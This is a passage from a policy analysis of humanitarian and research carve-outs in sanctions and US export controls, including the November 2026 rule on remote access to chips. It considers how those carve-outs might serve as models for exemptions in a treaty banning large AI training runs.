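A bank normally answers to a regulator that applies national or European law. If that law still forbids a payment, the UN exemption will not protect the bank in a local court. Chatham House therefore urged governments to write the exemption into domestic law without narrowing it, and to publish guidance, as OFAC had done for Afghanistan. Some governments acted directly, including Canada, which implemented the resolution under its United Nations Act, according to a witness in its parliament (openparliament.ca).

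Resolution 2664 does not cover sanctions that a state or the European Union adopts on its own authority. The US extended its new licenses to many such programs within days, but the EU was slower. In December 2022 Chatham House criticized European Commission guidance that treated even training as a possible breach of an asset freeze if the knowledge could bring a designated person financial benefits. EU governments also disagreed about wider safeguards in the sanctions related to Ukraine.

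Although the EU was not breaking the resolution, the difference could still lead an aid group to violate EU sanctions. Suppose the UN and the EU had both frozen the assets of an armed group that runs a port. A European charity on the UN's provider list could pay the group's port fees without violating the UN freeze, but it could still violate the EU's if the EU rules had no exemption of their own. By December 2024, according to McGowan and Debarre, the US, the UK and the EU had all taken steps to add humanitarian exemptions to their own sanctions.

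### What a treaty body for compute could copy

No treaty on AI training contains an exemption modeled on Resolution 2664, so applying its features to compute is hypothetical. The closed list of providers would probably help a cloud firm most, because the firm could check whether a university was listed without investigating its laboratory's research. A treaty body would do better to list institutions by name than by category, because under Resolution 2664 a bank may have to find out for itself whether an NGO takes part in a UN response plan.

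The list should limit which customers qualify but not who may supply them, as in paragraph 1. Any cloud firm, chip seller or bank could then serve a listed university without first seeking approval. The exemption should cover people only when they act for a listed institution, so that a professor's start-up does not inherit the university's place on the list. The treaty body would also need criteria for adding institutions and a deadline for answering their requests, both of which the Council left out. Otherwise an independent safety group could wait indefinitely while one government objected.

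A trial period could settle disputes over the most contested customers. Negotiators might agree at once on hospitals and teaching universities but disagree about researchers who deliberately train models to misbehave. Giving those researchers access for two years would let both sides argue from experience. The drafters would have to decide what happens when the trial ends. If the exemption lapses by default, as paragraph 2 provided, a single state with a veto can end it by blocking renewal, so a laboratory planning a four-year project cannot count on keeping its access to compute. If the exemption continues until members vote to end it, one veto is enough to keep a bad exemption in place.

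The reporting duty would need the most change. Resolution 2664 places the main burden on one official, who gathers information from everyone, and a similar arrangement would spare small laboratories from writing to every government. But yearly briefings are too infrequent for compute, because a barred run lasting a hundred days could start and finish between them. The treaty body would therefore also need advance notice of each large order, much as OFAC requires for legal defense funds, and could then use the yearly report to correct the list.

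A treaty body would also have to decide how much diversion it could accept. The Council tolerates some because a stolen truck of flour does limited harm. At a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, one 64-chip order diverted to a barred project would also do limited harm, since it would supply roughly an eighteenth of the chips needed for a hundred-day run. At 10²³ FLOP, the same order could complete the entire run in about 18 days at peak speed, so "reasonable efforts to minimize" diversion would be too weak a standard.

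## What do export rules exempt as research?

Resolution 2664 exempts money, goods and services used for relief work. Export law's main research exemption, by contrast, covers what scientists learn but generally not the equipment they use, which limits how much it could help a university that needs chips.

### The 1985 directive

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union and its allies were obtaining US technology through universities. The Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study of the problem, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The study concluded in 1982 that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little.

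President Ronald Reagan set the policy on September 21, 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). He ordered that the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control over federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government was to classify it, or make it formally secret. Agencies had to consider classification before awarding a grant.

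A scientist with an unclassified grant could therefore expect to publish freely. But the directive's last clause allows restrictions provided for in US statutes, and export controls rest on statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article from the period, reported that academics were relieved but argued that the directive and its cover memorandum left a loophole for renewed control.

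### The current test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The research exclusion is in section 734.8, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. The wording dates from June 2016, and BIS marks it as current in its reprint.

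Under that section, technology or software is "not subject to the EAR" if it arises from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish it. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the intention to publish is enough, even if no journal accepts the paper.

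The exclusion takes the information outside the regulations, so it works like an exemption rather than a license exception. Nobody has to apply, file a notice or appear on a list. The exclusion also covers applied research at any type of institution, so a company's laboratory can qualify if it intends to publish.

### How sponsors can forfeit the exclusion

A sponsor may read a draft before publication without affecting the exclusion, but only to check that the draft does not accidentally disclose confidential information the sponsor provided, or to protect patent rights if doing so causes no more than a temporary delay.

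Suppose an AI company gives the university laboratory a grant and some confidential data about one of its models. The results still qualify for the exclusion if the contract lets the company remove its own data from the draft, but they become subject to the EAR if it lets the company veto the paper. They qualify again once the veto expires or the company gives it up. While the results are subject to the EAR, whether sharing them requires a license depends on the technology, the destination and the recipient.

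Research can also lose its exemption if it limits who may take part. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, guidance from a US national laboratory, tells staff that they lose the exclusion if they accept citizenship-based restrictions on the research team.

AI safety researchers often have good reasons to accept such restrictions. A developer that lets outsiders test an unreleased model will usually insist on confidentiality, and a team that discovers how to make a model help with weapons may prefer not to publish the method. Section 734.8 partly solves this problem by letting researchers voluntarily submit their work to US government review before publication. The work still counts as intended for publication if they release it in line with that review.

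Publication would also be a poor test for exempting research from a training ban. Export controls are meant to keep valuable technology from adversaries, so there is little point in controlling something anyone can read. A training ban is meant to stop a dangerous system from existing, so a promise to publish the finished model would not make a barred project safer and might well make it more dangerous.

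Some universities describe the exclusion more narrowly than BIS does. The University of Akron's *Fundamental Research* and the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* both tell researchers that it does not cover work outside the United States, although section 734.8 contains no such limit. This is probably because the separate US arms export rules limit their own research exclusion to American universities, and compliance offices apply the stricter test to everything.

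### Basic research in Europe

The European Union has a narrower exemption for "basic scientific research". *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), the European Commission's non-binding guidance for research organisations, gives the legal definition. The work must be done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles and be "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The *EU list of dual use items* (2025) keeps the exemption, and the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) records no change to the list's general notes. British export law contains the same exemption.

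A project to stop models from deceiving their users could pass the American test, which accepts applied research, but fail the European one because it has a specific practical aim. European researchers can also rely on an exemption for information "in the public domain", but this covers only information already available without restrictions on passing it on. The American exclusion starts earlier, when the researchers intend to publish. A European team that emails an unpublished draft to a colleague in Brazil might therefore need a license if the draft contains technology on the control list. The Commission points out that much research contains none.

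A compute-supply offense that copied the European test could also exempt training runs that a treaty would forbid. For example, training a very large model purely to learn how abilities grow with size is arguably basic research.

### Publishing a method but not sending the chips

Both exemptions cover only information. The EU defines "technology" as specific information needed to develop, produce or use goods, so a chip does not count as technology. Section 734.8 covers only technology and software that come out of the research, and a note to it excludes controlled technology or software released to the researchers for use in their work. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* warns staff that the protection does not automatically extend to equipment or materials. Akron's guidance lists the physical shipment of tangible items among the activities outside the exclusion.

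Suppose the university laboratory is American, has bought its 64 H100s, and invents a way to train a model with half the usual FLOP. It can publish the paper and code online, even though readers in Beijing will be able to use them. It can also send an unpublished draft to a colleague at a Chinese university, because it intends to publish the work. Many training methods would probably not need a license anyway, since the control list mostly covers goods and the technology behind them.

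The colleague now wants to repeat the experiment and asks to borrow eight of the H100s, which together total about 128,000 TPP. The research exclusion doesn't apply, because the chips are equipment. The laboratory needs a license to send them to China unless another permission, such as an exception for small quantities, covers the shipment. The colleague's plan to publish might help the application but does not remove the need for a license.

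The same limit applies to documents. If the chip's manufacturer gave the laboratory confidential, export-controlled design information, the laboratory cannot share it with the colleague as fundamental research. Even showing it to a foreign student in the laboratory may count as a "deemed export" to the student's home country.

The laboratory could instead offer the colleague a login to the chips in the United States. Whether this is allowed depends on the separate rules for remote access to chips, because the research exclusion covers only technology and software, not computing time.

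A method that halves the compute needed would cut the chips required for the hundred-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP described earlier from 1,160 to about 580. The university may share that method with the whole world, even though it may not send eight chips. Governments accept this apparent inconsistency partly because they value open science and partly because they can stop chips at a border far more easily than ideas.

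If legislators copied the wording of section 734.8 into a compute-supply offense, it would not protect the cloud firm that wants to rent 64 H100s to the laboratory, because the firm supplies processing power, not research results. The wording would help only if the offense also covered advice or technical assistance to barred projects. It could then protect a scientist whose published method a barred project later used.

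### Intrusion software and the researchers it affected

Computer security offers a closer parallel to AI safety, because people who defend systems often have to study and build tools for attacking them. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to its controls. Broadly, this is software designed to get past a computer's defenses and then take data or run an outsider's instructions.

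Members controlled the platforms that operate and deliver intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it, but not the software itself, as Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains. The technology control caused the most trouble for researchers. Someone who finds a flaw in a program often has to write code that exploits it, both to prove the flaw is real and to help the maker repair it. Sending that work abroad could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software.

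The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to apply the new controls in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. According to BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters argued that the controls covered more than intended, imposed heavy licensing burdens on legitimate business, and could cripple security research. The US government returned to the Wassenaar group in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the controls instead of revising its own draft.

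The changes the group published in December 2017 narrowed the control on platforms to "command and control" tools and excluded products that only deliver basic software updates. Most importantly for researchers, they also excluded technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

HSF Kramer's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2021) quotes the American definitions of both terms. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them, in order to resolve it. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. Both definitions depend on who receives the information and why, so a researcher who sells an unpublished flaw to a spy agency does not meet them.

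The exclusion applies to every type of recipient, including foreign governments, and needs no license. BIS can still ask for information about exchanges that rely on it, so the agency can check for abuse without making researchers file anything in advance.

This history suggests that negotiators should consult AI safety researchers before they adopt a ban. The United States did not apply the Wassenaar control until October 2021, eight years after it was adopted, and much of the delay came from repairing the original text. A ban on supplying "technology for developing dangerous AI" could have the same flaw, since researchers who train small models to misbehave are also developing such technology. An exclusion for reporting dangerous behavior to the developer or to a public safety institute would be fairly easy to write, but it would not protect access to the computing power the experiment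 needs.

### License Exception ACE

BIS also created a license exception in its 2021 rule, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), to permit legitimate exports of the tools themselves. After further comments, it revised the exception in *Information Security Controls* (2022). The eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, current to August 2026, still has a source date of May 26, 2022. ACE is more relevant to compute than the fundamental research exclusion because it covers equipment and software as well as information.

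ACE permits exports to most countries and sets no limit on quantity. Its conditions concern the recipient and the purpose. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the rules are stricter for governments in Group D, whose members raise various security or weapons concerns for the United States. In two of its subgroups, which include China, private recipients also face limits. For a platform that controls intrusion software, the results look like this:

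| Recipient | Does ACE permit the export? |
|---|---|
| Private company in Germany | Yes |
| Bank or hospital in China | Yes |
| Private security firm in China | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| State-run research institute in China | No |
| National incident response team in Israel | Yes, for handling incidents, disclosing vulnerabilities or criminal investigations |
| Anyone in Iran | No |

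Whoever the recipient is, ACE does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with an information system without its owner's authorization. A company can use ACE to sell testing tools to a bank that will test its own network, but not if the company has signs that the bank plans to break into a rival's network.

BIS expected few exporters to need licenses. It counted 980 shipments in the existing categories in 2020, worth about $39 million. Of these, 120 shipments, worth about $1.9 million, went to countries where it assumed ACE would not apply. BIS had no equivalent trade data for the new categories, so the true share of shipments needing a license could be higher or lower.

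Like a closed list of providers, a similar exception for compute would let the cloud firm check who the customer is instead of what it will train. But ACE's restrictions on government users do not suit AI safety. Several countries test advanced models through public institutes, and an exception copied from ACE would exclude such institutes in Group D countries. The parties to a treaty that included those countries would probably want their institutes to take part.

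The purpose condition also works less well for AI. Owners of computer systems are the likely victims of an intrusion, so their consent is good evidence that a test is legitimate. A barred training run endangers people outside the project, so the project's consent is not evidence that they are safe. A compute exception would need another sign of legitimacy, such as approval from a public body or a limit on the amount of compute.

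### The Huawei license

Security researchers needed permission to deal with the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei after the US restricted exports to it. On May 16, 2019, BIS added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List, which names organizations that the US government considers a risk to its security or foreign policy. Exporters then needed a license to send these companies almost anything subject to the EAR.

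Four days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) took effect. For 90 days, it partly restored the earlier rules for four activities: maintaining existing networks, supporting existing handsets, security research and vulnerability disclosure, and work on 5G standards in recognized international bodies. Exporters had to write a certification statement before each use and keep it in their records. The Department of Commerce (2019) explained that the license gave network operators time to make other arrangements.

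The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the license repeatedly, the last time to August 13, 2020, in *Temporary General License* (2020). By then BIS had asked the public whether to continue the license and had received 25 comments. All thirteen companies and trade associations that replied supported it, and some described the risk of leaving millions of phones without security updates. The other twelve comments, from individuals or anonymous writers, were highly critical, and BIS reported strong calls among them to remove the license immediately.

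The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let the license expire. In *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), a rule effective August 17, it said that repeated short extensions created unneeded burdens for industry and government. It did not renew the permissions for networks and handsets, and it had already dealt with standards work in a separate rule that June. BIS kept only the license's permission for security research, which it made permanent in a footnote to the Entity List.

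According to White & Case's *BIS Issues Rules on the Scope of Entity List Restrictions*, the surviving permission is limited to "information regarding security vulnerabilities" in items that Huawei or its listed affiliates own, possess or control. It lifts only the extra requirement that comes with the Entity List, so an exporter must still follow the EAR's other rules.

BIS kept this permission because it served people other than Huawei. A flaw in a Huawei router endangers everyone whose data passes through it, including Americans. A similar argument could justify letting outside researchers warn a barred AI project that its model is leaking or can copy itself, even if the law forbids them to help the project in any other way. Without an express permission, a cautious lawyer might advise researchers not to give the warning.

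The license's 90-day terms would suit research even less than the two-year trial in Resolution 2664. The footnote has no expiry date, so researchers can rely on it when they plan their work.

A rule modeled on the footnote would not protect a cloud firm that rented 64 H100s to a barred project's safety team. The footnote lets people send Huawei information about flaws, but not equipment for research. Allowing computing power too would carry a much greater risk of diversion, because the project could use the chips to continue the training that the law forbids.

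## How do chip export rules treat small and low-risk users?

The research exclusion does not cover equipment, so a university's access to chips depends on the chip export rules. The United States has tried two ways to avoid burdening small or low-risk users with those rules. In January 2025 it extended its controls on advanced chips to the whole world, with an exception for small orders. In November 2026 it replaced that system with narrower controls that have fewer exceptions.

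### The low-volume exception of January 2025

BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, sorted countries into tiers and set quotas for some of them. It also created several license exceptions, including Low Processing Performance, which was meant for small orders.

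Under this exception, an exporter could ship chips without a license until the "ultimate consignee", the organization that finally receives the goods, had received 26.9 million TPP in a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The exception did not apply to arms-embargoed countries such as China or to sales through distributors, and it required notice to the government. The administration said it created the exception because universities and research bodies place small orders. But the test was quantity, so a hospital or start-up could have used it on the same terms.

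The university laboratory's 64 chips would have used less than 4% of the annual allowance. The university could have placed 26 such orders in a year without a license, assuming all its departments counted as one consignee.

The notice requirement and the exclusion of distributors made the limit easier to enforce. The notices would have let the government add up one buyer's orders from different sellers. If distributors could have used the exception, chips might have passed through several hands before reaching the real user, making the total for each user unreliable. But excluding distributors would have been awkward for a university that normally buys its servers from a local reseller.

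Because the allowance renews each year, a buyer that used all of it for three years would own about 5,000 H100s. Even one year's allowance exceeds the 1,160 chips needed to complete the hundred-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP described earlier, assuming they ran at peak speed. The exception therefore suited export policy, which mainly targeted much larger data centers, better than it would suit a training ban with a low threshold.

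The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), complained to the government that the rule applied to mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size", including consumer products and older chips. The complaint about cluster size seems overstated, since the Low Processing Performance exception was a concession based on size. But even for a small sale, a seller using the exception had to check its conditions and send a notice. A company with thousands of small customers might reasonably have seen that as a worldwide control on all of them.

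The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until May 15 (BIS, 2025). That May, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). The formal repeal in November 2026 removed the Low Processing Performance exception from the regulations. There is therefore no record of whether small buyers found sellers willing to rely on the exception, or whether larger buyers tried to divide their orders among front companies.

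### The narrower prohibition of November 2026

While the United States had no replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links demand for this rented access to the growth of data centers in Southeast Asia. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, is meant to end the practice. It has been in force since November 19, 2026, though BIS may still revise it in response to comments.

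The text uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where earlier rules used "AI", because Executive Order 14434 changed the government's terminology. The new term covers ordinary AI, including software that recommends products to shoppers. It does not mean the superhuman systems that Sanders and Casar propose to ban.

The main provision, the new section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from restricted countries. The data center can be anywhere in the world. The restricted countries are Macau and the members of Country Group D:5, which are under US arms embargoes. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A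 company headquartered elsewhere also counts as restricted if its ultimate parent is based in one of these countries.

A German university buying 64 H100s for its own researchers needs no exception from section 744.24, because the section does not forbid the sale. By contrast, the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled chip exports worldwide and then exempted small orders, measured by total processing performance (TPP). Section 744.24 also has a TPP limit, but that limit helps define which sales are forbidden in the first place.

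| | Low Processing Performance | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 26.9 million TPP | 12 million TPP |
| What counts toward it | Chips shipped to one recipient in a year | Computing power that restricted companies can use at one data center or several linked ones |
| Effect of staying within it | An exporter may use the exception instead of a license | The section's license requirement does not arise |
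| Paperwork for small users | Notice to the government | Records of the data center's customer checks |
| Exception for a particular use | None | Commercial recommender systems |

WilmerHale calls the new limit notably low and points out that the old exception allowed more than twice as much, but the two apply to different companies. The old exception, Low Processing Performance, was open to buyers outside the embargoed countries, so Chinese companies gained nothing from it. The 12 million limit measures access by companies from the embargoed countries, and it affects a Canadian start-up only if the start-up works for a restricted company.

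### Just below and just above 12 million TPP

Suppose a German data center has 5,000 H100s and rents 740 of them to a company based in Shanghai. Each H100 has a TPP of 16,000, so the Shanghai company can use 11.84 million TPP. This is below the limit, so section 744.24 does not require the data center's suppliers to get a license before shipping it more chips.

The Shanghai company then asks for 20 more chips, which would bring it to 760 chips and 12.16 million TPP. A supplier who knew about the arrangement would then need a license for further shipments to the data center. The data center would also need permission to go ahead, because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer. This applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips.

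The license requirement seems to cover all advanced chips going to the data center, not only those the Shanghai company will use. If the operator wanted to buy 64 more H100s for the German university laboratory, it would need a license for those too. The laboratory could lose its place because of another customer's order, even though its own project is well below any limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted companies from the rest. This might protect the laboratory if the sites are not linked.

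The section's aggregation rule treats data centers as linked if a network joins them so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Shanghai company rents 400 H100s in Frankfurt and 400 in Warsaw, it has 6.4 million TPP at each site, which is below the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is 12.8 million and the license requirement applies.

The rule counts linked sites together, but it does not appear to combine everything a customer rents from unrelated providers. The Shanghai company could perhaps rent 700 chips from each of three separate firms, for a total of 33.6 million TPP, without exceeding the limit at any of them. It would struggle to train a single model across all three, and connecting them closely enough to do so might make them linked. Low Processing Performance would have counted chips by recipient, so purchases from separate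 sellers would have gone toward the same total.

It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each restricted company separately or to all restricted companies at one data center combined. WilmerHale's description suggests the combined total, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit in terms of a single company. If WilmerHale's reading is right, a data center that already rents 740 H100s to the Shanghai company could exceed the limit by renting 20 to a small Chinese medical start-up. The data center would then have a reason to refuse the start-up, whose order is worth less.

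Small data centers face a separate risk. BIS maintains that an older provision, section 744.23, already covers chips supplied for a restricted company that is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center, meaning it uses more than half of the computing power. If a local provider owns 100 H100s and rents 60 of them to the Shanghai company, those 60 chips total 960,000 TPP, only 8% of the limit in section 744.24. But the company is using most of the data center, so on BIS's reading the provider's chip supplier needs a license. A provider fifty times larger could rent out the same 60 chips without triggering this requirement.

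The rules for buying chips are stricter than those for renting them. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporters need a license to send advanced chips to an entity that is based in a restricted country or has its ultimate parent company there, even if the entity itself is elsewhere. BIS issued the guidance in May 2026, but the requirement dates from November 2023. The Shanghai company's subsidiary in Munich might therefore be able to rent 740 H100s from a large data center without a license, but buying even eight would require one.

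### When the data center will not answer

A chip supplier often sells to a data center without dealing with the data center's customers. Section 744.24 makes the supplier responsible for obtaining information about how the data center checks its customers, including whether people in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of them. The supplier must be able to provide that information to BIS.

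Law firms describe differently what happens when a data center cannot or will not provide enough information. Katten and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explain that BIS will presume the supplier knows of a prohibited use, while the National Law Review (2026) treats the missing information only as a "red flag". The practical effect may be the same, since a careful supplier would stop the sale in either case. But a red flag leaves more room for other evidence, which could matter to a small data center whose customers have signed confidentiality agreements.

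A supplier can sometimes use arithmetic instead of investigating its customers. A data center with 500 H100s and no linked sites has only 8 million TPP, so it cannot exceed the 12 million TPP limit in section 744.24 for any customer. The supplier would not need to ask about each customer to establish this, but it would still need to know whether a restricted company uses more than half of the machines. A compute-supply offense could give suppliers a similar shortcut by setting its limit on the whole facility.

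Larger data centers need to look beyond their direct customers. Holland & Knight reports that BIS's prohibition also covers customers from unrestricted countries that train AI models for a company in a restricted country, take part in such training, or provide models to that company. This could affect academic collaborations. A Dutch university that uses 800 rented H100s to train a model jointly with a company in Beijing would probably be covered. A 64-chip project with the same company would not reach the limit by itself.

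The rule divides responsibility between the chip supplier and the data center. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the supplier's responsibility depends on what it knows at the time of the transaction. If it ships chips without a license, it must tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS's permission. After that, the data center has to watch for changes. This division is also reasonable for a compute offense, because a chip seller can't monitor its customers for years, while a cloud firm can at least see who has an account.

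BIS can also require a license by telling a supplier that particular items present an unacceptable risk of reaching a restricted use. OFAC's director has a similar power to exclude someone from a general license.

### The exception for commercial recommender systems

The exclusion for commercial recommender systems is the only exception in section 744.24 that depends on what the customer does with the chips. BIS does not consider these systems to be the same national security threat. A Chinese online shop could therefore rent 2,000 H100s to rank products for its customers, even though that is 32 million TPP. The law firms mention no upper limit in their accounts.

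The software must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. It must do so based on users' behavior, their past transactions or the features of the items. The supplier must also file an online report with BIS but does not need BIS to approve it, so the exception works more like OFAC's rule for legal defense funds than like a specific license.

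The word "exclusively" in this definition rules out mixed use. If the shop uses its chips for recommendations during the day and trains a customer-service chatbot on them at night, the arrangement no longer qualifies, because the chatbot generates new text. Adding a feature that writes product descriptions would also disqualify it. Banning mixed use makes the rule easier to state, but the data center may have no way to tell what the chips are doing at night unless the customer agrees to monitoring.

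WilmerHale describes the exception as applying when the data center provides computing power only for recommender systems, while Holland & Knight describes it as covering the computing power provided exclusively for them. Taken literally, WilmerHale's wording would make the exception of little use to an ordinary cloud firm, which has many kinds of customers. Holland & Knight's reading seems more sensible, since the danger of a recommender system does not depend on who else rents space in the building.

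BIS chose recommender systems, a use that companies can define narrowly and run continuously for years. A similar exception for academic research would be difficult to use because university projects often change direction. Even if the exception covered every kind of research, an "exclusively used" test would put a laboratory in breach as soon as a student used an idle chip for a start-up.

### Universities and the word "company"

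BIS's summary of the rule, the rule's opening background section and the law firms' accounts of section 744.24 describe no exception for universities or AI safety research. They identify recommender systems as the only exempt use. Section 744.24 also makes the general license exceptions unavailable unless BIS provides otherwise, according to the National Law Review. The rule is 132 pages long and may discuss universities elsewhere, but a cloud firm would be unwise to assume an unannounced exception exists.

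Whether the restrictions cover a Chinese university depends on how the rule describes the recipient. The summary refers to "companies" based in restricted countries, and a university isn't usually a company. But the background section describes the new control as covering access for "an entity", which ordinarily includes a university, and Holland & Knight quotes the phrase "for an entity" from section 744.24 itself. If a Chinese university wanted to rent 800 H100s, the data center renting them out would therefore probably need a license, and most suppliers would assume so to be safe.

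This uncertainty has little effect on small academic projects, because a Chinese university renting 64 chips from a large data center is far below 12 million TPP. It matters more if BIS counts several restricted customers together, or if many research groups share one machine. It would also affect a public institute in a restricted country that wanted to test advanced models for safety. BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, so the institute could argue that its work is beneficial, but neither it nor its supplier could count on approval.

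A treaty that adopted the November 2026 approach would need to clearly define the recipients of a prohibited supply. "Any person or organization" would be safer wording. The treaty could then expressly exempt universities if its members wanted to, instead of leaving them outside the ban because of an ambiguous noun.

### Small buyers in five countries

The November 2026 rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. The requirement applies regardless of the number of chips or their intended use.

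Suppose a university in São Paulo wants to buy 64 H100s. If the AI Diffusion Rule had been enforced, the seller could have used the Low Processing Performance exception for small orders, since Brazil is not under a US arms embargo. In practice, the university could have bought the chips without a license until November 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Brazil is one of five countries now facing the license requirement for the first time. The seller now has to apply for a license unless one of the few remaining exceptions fits. BIS imposed this requirement in the same rule that repealed the small-order exception, which could have covered buyers like this university.

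The National Law Review lists what BIS will consider when it reviews these applications:

- the effect on US national security and foreign policy
- the strength of the destination country's export controls
- how well that country works with BIS on enforcement.

Two of these factors concern the buyer's government, which a university can't change. A small order from a well-known institution might still do well on the national security factor. But the university has to wait for the decision, and some sellers may not think a 64-chip order is worth an application.

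The rules are looser for American organizations. Shipments to these countries need no license if the final recipient or user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. Instead, the supplier must report the previous month's shipments to BIS at the start of each month, giving the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An American university's branch campus in Singapore would presumably qualify, but a Singaporean university would need a license for the same chips.

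This exemption is based on nationality, so it would be a poor model for a treaty among equal members. The monthly reports are more useful because they could reveal split orders without delaying any sale. They would expose a front organization later than advance notice would, but they would burden honest buyers much less.

### Disputes about legal authority and past conduct

The November 2026 rule may still change, and one question is whether BIS had the power to issue all of it. In 2009 BIS advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export rules, and it confirmed that advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that in January 2026 the House of Representatives overwhelmingly passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have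 expanded the law to cover remote access. BIS supported the bill, but it has not become law.

WilmerHale sees this history as a reason to doubt that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 supports every part of the rule. If BIS already had the power to regulate remote access, it is unclear why it asked Congress for a new statute. BIS can answer that it is controlling chips, which are plainly subject to its rules, based on how people will use them. That argument is strongest when an American supplier ships new chips to a data center, and weaker when BIS requires a foreign operator that already has the chips to get a license to keep renting them out. WilmerHale also notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition such a license would lift.

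Legislators who want to make it an offense to rent computing power to a barred project could avoid this dispute by naming renting in the statute. If the statute banned only chip sales and an agency later extended the ban to cloud services, the agency would probably face the same objection as BIS.

BIS's treatment of past conduct may worry suppliers more. BIS says it is clarifying that its 2023 controls already covered chips sent to a third country mainly to provide computing power to a Chinese company, and it advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier arrangements contestable. The *Toaster* article argues that BIS is applying the prohibition retroactively, after a period when companies had good reason to think renting was lawful.

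The dispute matters for any carve-out that depends on official advice. A cloud firm that accepts a university's order because an agency has published favorable guidance needs to know that the agency will not reinterpret the same rule three years later. OFAC gives its users some protection, since changes to its licenses do not alter the legal status of earlier transactions. A law creating a compute offense could similarly provide that a supplier who followed published guidance in good faith commits no crime, even if the agency later withdraws the guidance.

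The new rule applies in full, apart from short transition periods. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules. Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so a university or safety group can still ask for an exception. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government about issuing it. The rule appears not to have been amended by December 3, 2026, when Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney described the same 12 million limit and recommender exception.

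## Did earlier carve-outs reach their users, and were they abused?

The United States never enforced the small-order exception of January 2025, so there is no evidence about whether small buyers could have used it. Humanitarian exemptions, the internet license for Iran and older export exceptions have a longer history. Charities and software users have complained that suppliers refused to serve them despite these exemptions, and governments have complained that the wrong people benefited. The evidence comes mainly from small surveys, interviews and official reports, and many of the people who supplied it wanted a particular answer.

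### Banks and charities after Resolution 2664

A single survey can show that banks still refuse charities, but showing that an exemption made refusals rarer requires figures from before and after, ideally for the same organizations. Only one published comparison of that kind appears to exist for Resolution 2664, and it covers a single large aid organization, the Norwegian Refugee Council. Debarre (2024), in *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action from the Unintended Effects of Sanctions*, reports that banks investigated 40% fewer of the council's payments in the months after the resolution. But by November 2023, the council was reporting a 300% spike in de-risking.

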